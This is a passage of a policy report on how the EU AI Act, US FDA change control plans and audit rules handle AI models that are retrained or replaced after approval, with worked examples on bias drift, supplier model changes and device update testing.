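Those requirements include risk management, data governance, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. A change of name or of parameters doesn't count unless it affects one of them.

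The European Commission's *Recital 128*, which is explanatory text, is stricter than the definition. It treats a system as new whenever a change "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. The definition requires that the change actually affect compliance. Recitals help interpret the articles but don't override them. The difference matters for retraining because nobody knows what a retrained model does until somebody tests it. That uncertainty alone could make the system new under the recital's wording, while the definition's wording lets the provider test the new version and conclude that nothing relevant has changed.

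A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, even if only its current user continues to use it, according to the Act's text in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*. For credit and hiring systems, the provider again does the assessment without an outside assessor. A customer who substantially modifies a system becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on a provider's duties.

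The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn, whose changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The recital describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That fits online learning well, but less so a team that retrains a model every quarter and picks the best of several candidates. Such a team may not need the exception, though, because the definition already leaves out any change the provider foresaw or planned.

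This gives providers a reason to describe future changes broadly. A provider that writes "we will retrain the model regularly" has arguably foreseen every later version. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) calls the scope of the first assessment a strategic choice for providers, but reads the exception as covering only changes within the limits of the original risk assessment. That reading is sensible, because otherwise providers with the vaguest descriptions would have the most freedom.

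Article 15(4) also requires developers of systems that continue to learn to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The rule clearly applies to a police model that sends officers back to districts because officers found crime there before. It is less clear whether it applies to a hospital model when treatment makes flagged patients look low-risk in the next year's data, because the original warnings were correct, not biased.

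Drift alone can't make a system new under the definition, because nobody has changed it. The Act deals with drift through Article 72, which requires providers to monitor performance throughout their systems' lifetime. A provider whose unchanged triage model has started to overestimate risk may have to correct it, but doesn't need a new conformity assessment until it changes the model.

### Dates, older systems and missing guidance

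These rules don't apply until December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that postponed them, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

Systems already on the market or in service by the relevant date fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A system counts as already on the market or in service if the first unit of its type and model was sold or put into use by the relevant date, so a vendor can keep selling an unchanged older design to new customers.

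It is unclear whether retraining falls under "significant changes" in design. The regulation uses that phrase here rather than "substantial modification", and it doesn't mention retraining. Suppose a private lender starts using a credit model in November 2027 and refits it every month with the same inputs and the same algorithm. By 2030 every parameter may be different, but the lender could argue that the design never changed. If that argument succeeded, a model could keep changing for years without coming under the high-risk rules.

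The Commission's guidelines on substantial modification could settle such questions, but they were still in preparation when CERRE published its paper in June 2026, and don't seem to have appeared by early December. The Commission released draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk on 19 May, Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded expected the final version of those guidelines by the end of the year. The Commission also has to publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply. This guidance will include a template, which the new regulation makes voluntary.

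### A retrained hiring tool and a lowered cut-off

CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Its paper, by Daniel Schnurr of the University of Regensburg, tests the Act's definition on invented cases. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that gave support or input to the series. CERRE states that they are not responsible for the content, but companies that often update their systems would benefit from a narrow definition, so the recommendations deserve more scrutiny than the cases.

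In the first case, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer later uses it to assess employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. These steps change the system's purpose, data and functions, and CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the changes weren't anticipated in the first assessment.

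CERRE then describes smaller changes and leaves the answer open. In one case, the retailer periodically retrains the model on the latest 12 months of applications, and results shift between demographic groups. Suppose the retailer opened several shops near universities last year, so most of the new training data came from students. Before retraining, the tool shortlisted 30% of applicants under 40 and 27% of older ones, an impact ratio of 0.90. Afterwards, it shortlists 31% and 23%, a ratio of 0.74. If the two groups are equally large, the overall share shortlisted falls only from 28.5% to 27%, so staff may not notice the wider gap between them.

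Providers have to look for and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but the Act sets no maximum acceptable gap between groups. Whether this update is substantial therefore depends heavily on what the provider wrote in the first assessment. If the provider planned yearly retraining and promised a ratio of at least 0.80, the new version is outside the plan. If it planned the retraining but gave no limit, it can argue that it foresaw the change, and a regulator can reply that the first assessment did not cover a version with these results.

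CERRE suggests that a significant change in bias should count as a sign of substantial modification, but also that routine changes should generally stay outside the rules so that companies aren't afraid to improve their systems. These suggestions conflict in this example, because retraining on fresh data is routine but changes bias significantly. The first is the better guide, because the bias disadvantages an older applicant just as much when its cause is routine.

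In another variant, the staff use the vendor's settings to lower the shortlist cut-off or change the scoring weights. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply.

| Cut-off | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100 (20%) | 90 (18%) | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 200 (40%) | 140 (28%) | 0.70 |

Nobody has changed the model's parameters, and more women now reach the shortlist, but the ratio has fallen well below the four-fifths threshold. An auditor can check cut-offs in advance by having the model score a set of test applicants, then calculating the result at every cut-off the settings allow. The provider can then block the cut-offs that fail. Weights are harder to check because five weights with ten possible values each give 100,000 combinations, so the provider would need to restrict the choice or require a new test for each setting.

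A company can also introduce the new version gradually by trying it on a few applicants first. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 covers that testing separately and requires a testing plan, registration and informed consent. CERRE notes that such a trial within an existing service could count either as development or as use of a modified system. If the new version decides 5% of real applications, an audit of the old version is no evidence of how the company treated those applicants.

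CERRE suggests checking periodically whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification, though it wants regulators to weigh the extra work for companies. Suppose the rules treat an update as substantial if it widens a subgroup gap by at least 3 points. Four updates that each widen the gap by 2 points would all pass individually, although together they would widen it by 8. A provider that has kept the assessed version can detect this by testing it alongside the current one, so the check needn't take much work.

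### A hospital score that other systems use

In CERRE's second case, a hospital has four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate to suggest anaesthetic doses. System C monitors patients on the ward and alerts staff when one gets worse. Its alarms are more sensitive for patients System A rated high-risk. System D uses System C's output to help allocate beds and decide on discharges.

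The vendor of System A recalibrates it on more recent patients, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. A plan drawn up in advance covers the update, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But the vendors of Systems B and C validated their systems with System A's old scores.

Suppose System A used to give a 78-year-old patient a 12% risk of serious complications and now gives her 8%, which is closer to the truth. The hospital counts 10% and above as high-risk, so she no longer counts as high-risk. System C raises an alarm at a heart rate of 110 for high-risk patients and 130 for the rest. After the operation, her heart rate reaches 120. System C would have called a nurse under her old score but doesn't now, although System A has improved and nobody has changed System C.

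The Act's definition applies to changes to one system at a time, so CERRE finds it unclear where the modification has taken place and who is responsible for it. CERRE also notes that the Act contains little on how companies along the supply chain should notify each other of changes. Only the hospital is sure to know how the four systems are connected. Before installing the update, it could run System C on last month's patients twice, once with System A's old scores and once with its new ones, and count the alarms that disappear. Until System C's vendor adjusts its thresholds, the hospital could keep a copy of the old System A running to supply scores to System C. Doctors would then see two different risk scores for some patients, so staff would need to know which score to use for which purpose.

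### When the supplier controls the model

Many organisations now rent a large language model from a supplier and send requests to it by name over the internet. The supplier can change or replace the model without the customer doing anything. In one of CERRE's variants, a vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the retailer's hiring tool, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) repeated the same audit over 13 months to find out how such changes affect an audit, with 248,400 requests to models from five suppliers. Each request contained a startup pitch and a short profile of the founder, and the model had to decide whether to invest and how much. The profiles differed only in the founder's name, which suggested gender and origin, and in the university. Half the founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the other half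 less prestigious universities in the same three countries. Each model judged each of the 216 profiles 25 times per pitch.

Facchini examines whether a measurement of the extra money that models gave to founders from elite universities stays accurate. Facchini doesn't call this premium unfair, because education isn't a legally protected characteristic and the premium may have an economic justification.

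The premium was positive in all 16 tests on the main pitch, which covered four models in September 2025, six in September 2026 and six in October 2026. When Facchini tried six models on six pitches, the premium was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations. All three exceptions came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The models were much less stable. Of the four tested in 2025, the suppliers had retired two within a year, and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and version date. Its premium had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, or from about €17,000 to €13,000 per founder. A premium for French names had fallen from 0.30 to zero. The model received identical instructions both times.

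The evidence that GPT-4.1 had changed is reasonable but not overwhelming. A joint test of nine effects found a difference between the two years (p = 0.005). But the study used only 36 founder names, and when Facchini allowed for differences between names and for the number of tests, no single effect had changed significantly. The records from 2025 also don't show which model answered. The study can therefore show that the answers given under the name GPT-4.1 changed, but not why.

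Newer models from the same suppliers had premiums of different sizes. These are the average extra amounts for founders from elite universities, with refusals counted as zero:

| Supplier | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €12,966 | €24,987 |
| Google | €32,141 | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek | €31,421 | €75,055 |
| Mistral | €24,084 | €19,691 |

The overall pattern of effects differed between the old and new models in all four pairs, but the premium changed significantly only for DeepSeek after the strictest correction for multiple tests. Only the OpenAI models were tested on the same day, so the other differences may partly reflect changes in how the suppliers ran the models during the year.

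An audit of DeepSeek's models could miss a growing bias if it checked only how much money funded founders received. Among those founders, the elite premium fell by more than two-thirds, from €30,435 in the old model to €9,403 in the new one. But the gap between elite and other founders in the share who received any money rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. The new model favoured elite founders mostly by funding them more often, so an audit would also need to compare how often each group was funded.

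### How much warning customers get

Facchini also examined the public documents of the five suppliers and of Together AI, the company that hosted DeepSeek's models. They state the following minimum notice for retiring a generally available model:

| Company | Stated notice | Notice given for the 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months |
| Google | None | About 3.5 months |
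| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Not documented |
| Anthropic | 60 days | None tested in 2025 |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice period stated in their own policies. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but it gave no reason in this case. None of the contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same, and the notice periods appear in documentation that suppliers can edit. One author coded these documents with the help of a language model. Large customers may have negotiated better terms.

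Suppliers can also change which model a name refers to. On 8 October 2026, Google began answering requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash, less than two months after releasing the older model. Google announced this in its public changelog but not in the model's answers. A customer who never read the changelog could have kept citing an audit of a model it no longer used.

Even a fixed version may change in some respects. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that its infrastructure changes a few times a year, which can affect a model's output. Anthropic promises that its fixed versions stay the same, but the promise does not cover infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. On 1 July 2026 it brought back Claude Fable 5 with the same parameters and a new safety filter. A customer who compared only the parameters would have found no difference, although some requests could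 have received different answers.

### When audit evidence expires

Facchini explains these results with a theory of "evidence anchoring", which holds that how long an audit remains useful depends on two things. The first is whether the audited property belongs to a single model or to a whole class of similar models, for instance because their developers trained them on similar data. The second is whether the organisation answerable for the decisions controls changes to the model, or somebody else does.

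For rented language models, the theory predicts that a bias shared by the whole class will persist, but evidence about any particular model will stop applying. This can happen through "version drift", where the supplier keeps the model but changes how it runs, or "product drift", where another model replaces it or it becomes unavailable. Both are changes to the model, unlike the drift that comes from changes in the people it scores. The customer can't tell from the audit or the model's answers when the evidence has stopped applying, but is still responsible for the decisions.

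One proposed remedy is for auditors to test a supplier's successive models as a class. Another is to require suppliers to keep fixed versions stable, give notice of changes and identify the exact version in every answer. The second is more useful for a high-risk model. A class audit might show that models of this kind favour elite founders, but a regulator who has set a maximum acceptable gap needs to know the current model's gap. Version labels may not reveal every change, however. The premium in Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks under the same label, though Facchini can't rule out chance.

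The theory needs more testing. Facchini developed it after seeing the results from September 2025 and September 2026, so those results can't confirm it independently. All the tests cover one task and one of the four combinations of property and control. The study also deliberately used a bias that was large and common to all the models. The French-name premium apparently vanished from GPT-4.1, which suggests that other biases may be less persistent. Auditors can only find out which biases persist by testing the new models.

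Running a model in-house doesn't keep audit evidence valid for longer if the model keeps retraining. Facchini argues that the classic audit still works when an organisation runs the model itself. But a bank that refits its own credit model every night has complete control over it, and last month's audit may still be wrong about tonight's version. Control does let the bank know when the model changed and keep a copy of the old version.

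### Expiry by date or by change

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who use AI tools in hiring to commission an independent bias audit, which they can rely on for up to a year. If an employer's tool ran on Gemini 3.7 Flash and passed its audit on 14 September 2026, the employer could rely on that audit until the following September. But Google redirected requests to the newer model 24 days after that date, so for more than eleven months of that year the tool would be running on a model the auditor never tested.

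A fixed deadline still has advantages. Anybody can check whether an audit is more than a year old, and the employer can't avoid a new one by calling its updates minor. The deadline also requires a new audit when the applicants have changed but the model hasn't. Audits triggered only by changes to the model would miss that kind of drift.

Facchini would instead make suppliers announce changes and treat each announcement as a trigger for a new audit. This would have caught the Gemini replacement, but it depends on somebody reporting the change. It is also impractical if every change counts, because a model that retrains every night would need 365 audits a year. The trigger therefore needs a threshold, such as a set share of flipped decisions or a subgroup gap beyond a stated limit, measured against the audited version. Somebody has to run that smaller test after every update, but most of it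 can be automated.

The two approaches work better together. A change to the model brings the next audit forward, and the calendar sets the latest date for it. Neither quickly catches a change that the supplier doesn't announce. To detect such changes, the employer can send the same set of invented applications to the model every week and compare the answers, but first has to measure how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. In one of Facchini's tests, the elite premium of GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.27 standard deviations in the first half of the run and 0.42 in the second, so an employer who compared two small samples could easily mistake ordinary variation for an update.

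## Change plans approved in advance

A regulator that does not have time to examine every new version of a model can instead examine the procedure for producing new versions. A change plan describes future updates and their tests, and the regulator approves it together with the product. The maker can then release, without further approval, any update that the plan covers and that passes the tests. The United States allows this for medical devices and calls the plan a predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

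### From a 2019 proposal to the current guidance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay much the same afterwards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the agency generally requires a new submission when a device already on the market needs to change. In April 2019 it proposed an exception for machine learning software. A maker would describe the changes it expected to make and how it would keep the device safe, and could then make those changes without further review.

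Congress put advance approval of change plans into law in December 2022. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 360e–4*, a maker needs no new submission for a change that is consistent with an approved plan. The law covers all medical devices, with or without AI. Its main condition for approving a plan is that the device is safe and effective without the planned changes. The FDA may set performance requirements for the changed versions but doesn't have to, so patients' safety depends largely on how the agency reviews plans.

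The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives detailed advice for AI devices. The agency published a draft in April 2023 and finalised it on 4 December 2024. The August 2025 reissue, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends the same three-part plan. The guidance isn't binding. Staff explained in a webinar, the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), that plans are also optional, so a maker can still submit each change separately.

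### What a plan contains

- The description of modifications lists each planned change. It states whether people or software will make the change, and whether all users will get the same version. A maker might plan to retrain on new data from the same kind of patients, accept images from another source, or improve performance for a subgroup that had little data before.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release each change. It includes acceptance criteria fixed in advance. The test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites.
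- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together. It compares each changed version with the version that has none of the changes, which is the frozen model.

In the webinar, FDA staff advised makers to include in their plans only a few specific changes that they can test. The staff also suggested limits on what automatic updates may do.

### What still needs a new submission

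Planned changes have to stay within the device's intended use. For changes beyond that use, the maker generally has to apply again, as it does for any unplanned change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Minor changes need neither a plan nor a submission.

FDA staff gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers during a procedure. Its plan allows retraining to make it faster, as long as accuracy stays above a set level. Retraining makes it 20% faster with equivalent accuracy, so the maker can release the update. The maker would need a new submission to change the dose of the imaging drug used with the system, because the plan doesn't mention doses.

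A planned change that fails its tests will probably need a new submission too. If the maker releases the change anyway, the device would generally be "adulterated and misbranded" in law, according to the FDA guidance, and the agency could have it seized.

Most AI devices get clearance by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an older device. If the older device has a plan for changes, the law requires the comparison to use the version from before those changes. Otherwise, a device whose true positive rate had slipped from 90% to 88% under its plan could become the standard for its competitors. The changed version can still become the standard once the FDA has cleared it in a new submission.

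### Fibresolve, versions 1 and 2

Fibresolve is software that analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, lung scarring with no known cause. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), co-written by staff of the software's maker, IMVARIA, describes the first update.

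Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 combines the original network with a second one that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, which is the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. If any of these are missing, the software uses version 1. The maker trained the new network on the same group of patients as the old one, so the update did not retrain the model on newer patients.

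The plan required version 2 to meet the same targets as version 1, which were a true positive rate above 30% and a false positive rate below 20%. Version 2 also had to be "non-inferior", meaning that the data had to rule out a loss of 10 percentage points or more. The researchers ran both versions on the 300 patients from the study that supported the original authorisation, 83 of whom had the disease. Of the 300, 137 had the thin-slice scans that Fibresolve is intended for.

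| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, all patients | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| False positive rate, all patients | 13.4% | 12.0% |
| True positive rate, thin-slice scans | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| False positive rate, thin-slice scans | 17.5% | 15.5% |

Version 2 passed. Across all patients, the true positive rate rose by 3.6 points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to +9.1, so a loss of 10 points was very unlikely. Version 2 found three more patients with the disease and raised three fewer false alarms.

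The evidence that version 2 is better is weak, as Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge. The versions disagreed about 10 of the 300 patients, and the published rates imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. Two equally accurate versions would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. The paper reports a p-value of 1.00, but that test compares only how many patients each version flagged. Both flagged 63, so the test can't show which was more accurate.

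The margin is harder to defend than the result. Version 1 finds 41 of every 100 patients with the disease, so a 10-point margin would allow a version that missed nearly a quarter of those 41. The maker based the margin on the lower end, 31%, of the uncertainty interval for version 1's performance. With this method, a smaller original study would have produced a wider interval and a more lenient margin. Basing the margin on harm would mean first deciding how many missed diagnoses are acceptable.

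The plan also required checking that no subgroup did worse, but the researchers call their subgroup results exploratory because the groups were small. Among patients whose lung capacity was still good, both versions of the model found only 11.8% of those with the disease.

### The argument for change plans

The argument that a planned update is about as safe as one the regulator has reviewed individually rests on four premises:

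1. Makers can foresee the useful changes.
2. The tests in the plan catch harmful changes.
3. The test data stay representative, and repeated use doesn't wear them out.
4. The maker follows the plan.

Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, object that makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate changes when they apply. Past updates partly support this objection. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, found that makers had updated 101 of 416 AI devices, based on approvals up to July 2023. The most common update, in 55 devices, added a new task, such as extending a tool that detects wrist fractures to ankles and elbows. Many of these changes would probably alter the intended use, so a plan couldn't cover them. Poor foresight therefore makes plans less useful, but it doesn't make them dangerous, because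 a maker with an unforeseen change can still apply in the ordinary way.

The tests are a more serious concern because neither the US nor the EU rules define what counts as better or worse performance, as González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024) point out in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*. The maker has to decide, for example, what to do with a version that improves for one group of patients and gets worse for another.

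A change plan that tests updates only at a new hospital can miss harm at the original one, as an experiment by Wu and colleagues shows. They trained models to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays from each of three American hospitals, then retrained each model on 5,000 X-rays from one of the others. On average, the AUROC rose by 0.075 at the new hospital but fell by 0.176 at the original one. In the worst case, a model from Stanford would have been approved under such a plan even though it gained only 0.012 at the new hospital and lost 0.221 at Stanford.

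The loss is probably larger than necessary because the researchers retrained only on the new hospital's images. Mixing in old images is a known remedy for this kind of forgetting. The plan can also require tests at every hospital that will receive the update, or let each hospital keep its own version. With separate versions, an auditor would have to examine one model per hospital.

One advantage of non-inferiority tests is that an inconclusive result keeps the old version in place, because the maker has to show that any loss is smaller than the margin. But if each harmful version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a maker that submits ten of them has about a 40% chance of getting at least one through.

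The 300 patients in Fibresolve's test data came from registries and trials that collected cases between 2005 and 2018. Comparing the two versions on those scans shows how they differ on patients from at least eight years ago. Scanners and patients may have changed since then.

Reusing the same patients can also make a new version look better than it is. Suppose a maker builds 20 candidate versions, each with a real true positive rate of 80%, and tests them all on the same 100 people with a disease. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best of them will typically score about 87% by luck. If the maker submits that version, it will report a 7-point improvement that patients won't get. Nothing suggests that IMVARIA chose version 2 this way, but the risk grows with every version tested on those patients.

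Collecting new test cases for each update is slow and expensive for some devices. In the Fibresolve study, surgical tissue supported 95% of the reference diagnoses, and the median time from first assessment to diagnosis was 213 days. A maker could reasonably reuse the old cases for a first check and add a smaller set of recent ones before release.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the maker follows the plan. The maker runs the tests and records the results in its own quality system, and the FDA doesn't have to see them before release. Makers also have commercial reasons to prefer some results. Legal penalties are a deterrent, but they apply only if somebody discovers the violation. If a maker published its acceptance criteria in advance and the results afterwards, outsiders could check at least some of the work. The Fibresolve paper reports both and says that the plan had fixed the margin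 beforehand.

The argument is therefore strongest for a narrow plan, such as retraining the same model on more patients of the same kind and testing it on new cases each time. It is weaker for a plan that allows many kinds of change and tests them all on one old dataset.

### Ten small losses

A device can get steadily worse even if every update passes a fair test. Suppose it starts with a true positive rate of 90%, and its plan accepts any version that is less than 2.5 points worse than the previous one. Ten updates that each lose one point would all pass, and the rate would fall to 80%. Among 1,000 patients with the disease, the device would then miss 200 instead of 100.

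If the plan instead compares each version with the frozen original model, the first two updates pass, at 89% and 88%. The third fails because, at 87%, it is 3 points below the original.

Drug trial researchers call this kind of decline "bio-creep", and it can happen when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. A new version was acceptable if it was better on either the true positive rate or the false positive rate and no more than 5 points worse on the other. In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. Each version met the rule, but after two versions both measures were 1.25 points worse than at the start.

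In a second simulation, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. These are the true positive rates at the end, averaged over 50 runs:

| A new version has to be acceptable compared with | Steady decline | Rises and falls |
|---|---|---|
| (No updates allowed) | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
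| Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each new version only with the last approved one led to bio-creep in the first simulation. Comparing it only with the original prevented bio-creep, but in the second simulation this rule allowed later gains to be lost, because a version could be much worse than its predecessor and still beat the original. Requiring each version to be acceptable compared with every approved version worked well in both simulations. This stricter rule also limits how often a bad version is approved because of chance results, but it can delay good updates. When every proposed version was a large improvement, the true positive rate averaged 75% under this rule and 77% when versions were compared only with the last approved one.

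Comparing new versions with the frozen model is therefore necessary but not sufficient. The frozen model can also become too easy to beat. If the patients change and its true positive rate falls from 90% to 75%, a new version with 76% will pass even though that is far below the standard the regulator approved. A fixed minimum, such as Fibresolve's 30%, prevents this if the maker tests each new version on recent patients.

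The US guidance calls for a comparison with the unmodified device, which is the right starting point, but a plan's wording can be ambiguous. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe comparing versions with both the originally authorised version and "the prior version". These are the same model for version 2 but not for version 3. If each version only had to be non-inferior to the one before, the minimum would still apply, but the true positive rate could fall from 45% to little more than 30% over a few updates.

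Feng and colleagues mostly assumed that the patient population stayed the same, although models often keep retraining because the data have changed. In a simulation where the relative performance of the versions changed over time, even the stricter rule approved bad updates. The true positive rate averaged 69%, compared with 71% for the original model, and ended at 63%, compared with 77%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) confirms that such safeguards control errors only if the data distribution stays constant over the whole period.

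### Reviewing every version, or watching all of them

One alternative is the older system, in which the regulator approves every significant change. Someone outside the company sees the evidence before the new version is used on patients, and the company can't exploit a vaguely worded plan. But reviews are slow and expensive, so hospitals may keep using an outdated model. González and colleagues report that in July 2023, only seven of 35 European notified bodies, the organisations that assess devices, offered an audit within a year. With a year's wait, a hospital that wanted to retrain every quarter would have four versions waiting before the first was reviewed.

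Refusing updates can do harm too. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, a model started with data on only 20 patients and could retrain as more arrived. Without updates, its true positive rate stayed at 57%. Every policy that allowed updates raised it to about 95%. The starting model was unusually poor, so real gains would generally be smaller.

Babic and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2019, urged regulators to concentrate on continuously monitoring risk instead of deciding in advance which changes to allow. Monitoring can catch harm that nobody foresaw, and, unlike a change plan, it covers devices that drift without any update. But it finds problems only after some patients have been exposed to them, and it needs outcome data that may take months to arrive.

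The FDA's current system is poorly suited to continuous oversight. According to *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), a review by Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports of harm or malfunction involving 823 AI devices and found the reporting system inadequate. The system collects reports of individual incidents, so it can miss a gradual fall in accuracy. If a device's true positive rate falls from 90% to 85%, each additional missed patient looks like an ordinary error. Congress has asked the FDA to report on whether it needs new legal powers to monitor AI devices after release.

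Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review a device thoroughly every couple of years, while an automatic procedure approves updates in between. That seems better than relying on a plan indefinitely, because their procedures can't limit errors forever without rejecting many good updates. At each review, the experts could also replace the test data and check whether the original margin still makes sense.

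### AEGIS, a procedure for each update

Change plans need rules that a company can apply to an actual test result. Afdideh and colleagues, most of them at the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden, developed AEGIS to provide them. After each retraining, it runs a series of checks and stops at the first one that applies. In their demonstration with a model that predicts sepsis, the main rules were:

| Check, in order | Decision about the new version |
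|---|---|
| True positive rate below 65% | Reject |
| True positive rate below 66%, or more than 1.5 points below the first version's | Clinical review |
| Moderate change in the input data | Conditional approval |
| None of these | Approve |

A separate alarm covers the version already in use, because that version can fail whether or not the new one is acceptable. If both are bad, the hospital has no safe model, and someone needs to decide at once whether to switch off the one in use.

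The researchers tested 11 successive versions on a fixed set of 4,067 patients. The first version had a true positive rate of 72.3%. The seventh update scored 70.2%, above the 66% minimum but 2.1 points below the first version, so AEGIS sent it for clinical review. When they corrupted the training data for the tenth update, the rate fell to 42.8%, and AEGIS rejected it and raised the alarm.

The seventh update also shows why comparing only with the original is a weak check. Its true positive rate was nearly 11 points lower than the sixth update's 80.9%. If it had scored 71%, it would have passed this check despite a drop of almost 10 points. Part of the difference was a trade-off, since the false positive rate also fell, from 12% to 5%, but a clinician would surely want to know about the drop.

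AEGIS approved the eighth update, although it scored 69.7%, even further below the first version than the seventh update did. This approval is hard to reconcile with the rules, so an auditor using such a procedure should recalculate some of its decisions by hand.

Afdideh and colleagues call their thresholds illustrative, and they designed the later updates to trigger particular decisions, so the demonstration mainly shows that the software can carry out its rules. They also tested the drift detector on real data from two hospitals. It raised no false alarms at the lower threshold, and with batches of at least 500 patients it always detected the switch to the other hospital. The detector uses only inputs, so it can't detect concept drift. The true positive rate differed by up to 12 points between age groups or sexes without breaching any fairness threshold.

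### How many devices have plans

Before change plans were available, makers rarely reported retraining. Of the 416 devices studied by Wu and colleagues, only six (1.4%) had reports of retraining on new data. The reports for three of the six gave some indication of how much data had been added. The real number of retrained devices may be higher, because 22 other devices had model changes that the documents didn't explain. Wu and colleagues think makers have a stronger financial incentive to add features they can advertise than to improve the original model. The cost of new submissions probably mattered too.

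Change plans have had little effect so far, as few devices have one. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), a trade publication article, reports on research that Dabek and colleagues published in May 2026. They found 794 AI devices that the FDA had authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had a change plan. The agency granted the first plan in the third quarter of 2023. Dabek and colleagues call the low number a possible missed opportunity and say that the barriers to wider use have not been identified.

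The figure needs careful interpretation because many makers may not intend to change their models, and the final guidance appeared only in the second of the three years. It is also a count of plans, so it does not measure how often makers have used them.

Most of these plans have public documents, but the documentation is far from complete. Of the 43 devices, 90% had a public list of planned changes, 83% a protocol, 74% a plan for notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. All four were public for 72%, so for about 12 devices at least one was not publicly available. A public protocol may also omit the margin or the number of test patients, which an auditor would need to judge whether the tests could detect a harmful update.

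Of the plans that covered notification, 70% relied at least partly on changes to labels or instructions, while only 33% included a notice in the software itself. A doctor who has used a device every day for a year is unlikely to reread the instructions, and so may not learn about the update.

### Europe's proposed device reform

European device law doesn't yet have an equivalent of the US plans, although the AI Act makes an exception for foreseen changes. Under the device rules, an update may count as a significant change and require a new assessment. Freyer and colleagues report that the resulting cost and paperwork often lead manufacturers to sell devices whose models never change.

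In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform that would add change plans to the device rules. A maker would submit the plan with its application and could later make the planned changes without a new authorisation. As of late August 2026 the proposal was still going through the legislature, and a committee of the European Parliament had drafted amendments. The proposal may therefore change or fail to pass.

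Freyer and colleagues, whose affiliations include the device maker Philips, welcome the plans but consider them a partial solution because the proposal covers only changes that makers can anticipate when they apply. It wouldn't accommodate a diagnostic model that learns continuously from new data in ways nobody has specified. They are right about the limit, but it may be reasonable for high-risk devices, because a maker that can't say how its model will change will also struggle to say which tests would show that it is still safe.

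A maker in Europe would also have to satisfy both medical device law and the AI Act. Lawmakers rejected a proposal to exempt medical devices from the AI Act's main high-risk requirements, but they allowed the Commission to limit those requirements where device law already gives equal protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these limits. Until then, a maker can't be sure that a change plan written for the device rules will also satisfy the AI Act. Freyer and colleagues want official guidance on how to use change plans, including what evidence a change outside the plan would need and what should trigger a reassessment.

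## Tests and guarantees that hold across updates

A change plan may call for a bias test after every update. If a lender retrains a perfectly fair model every month and tests each version on separate data, with the usual 5% chance of a false alarm per test, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46% over a year (1 − 0.95^12) and 95% over five years.

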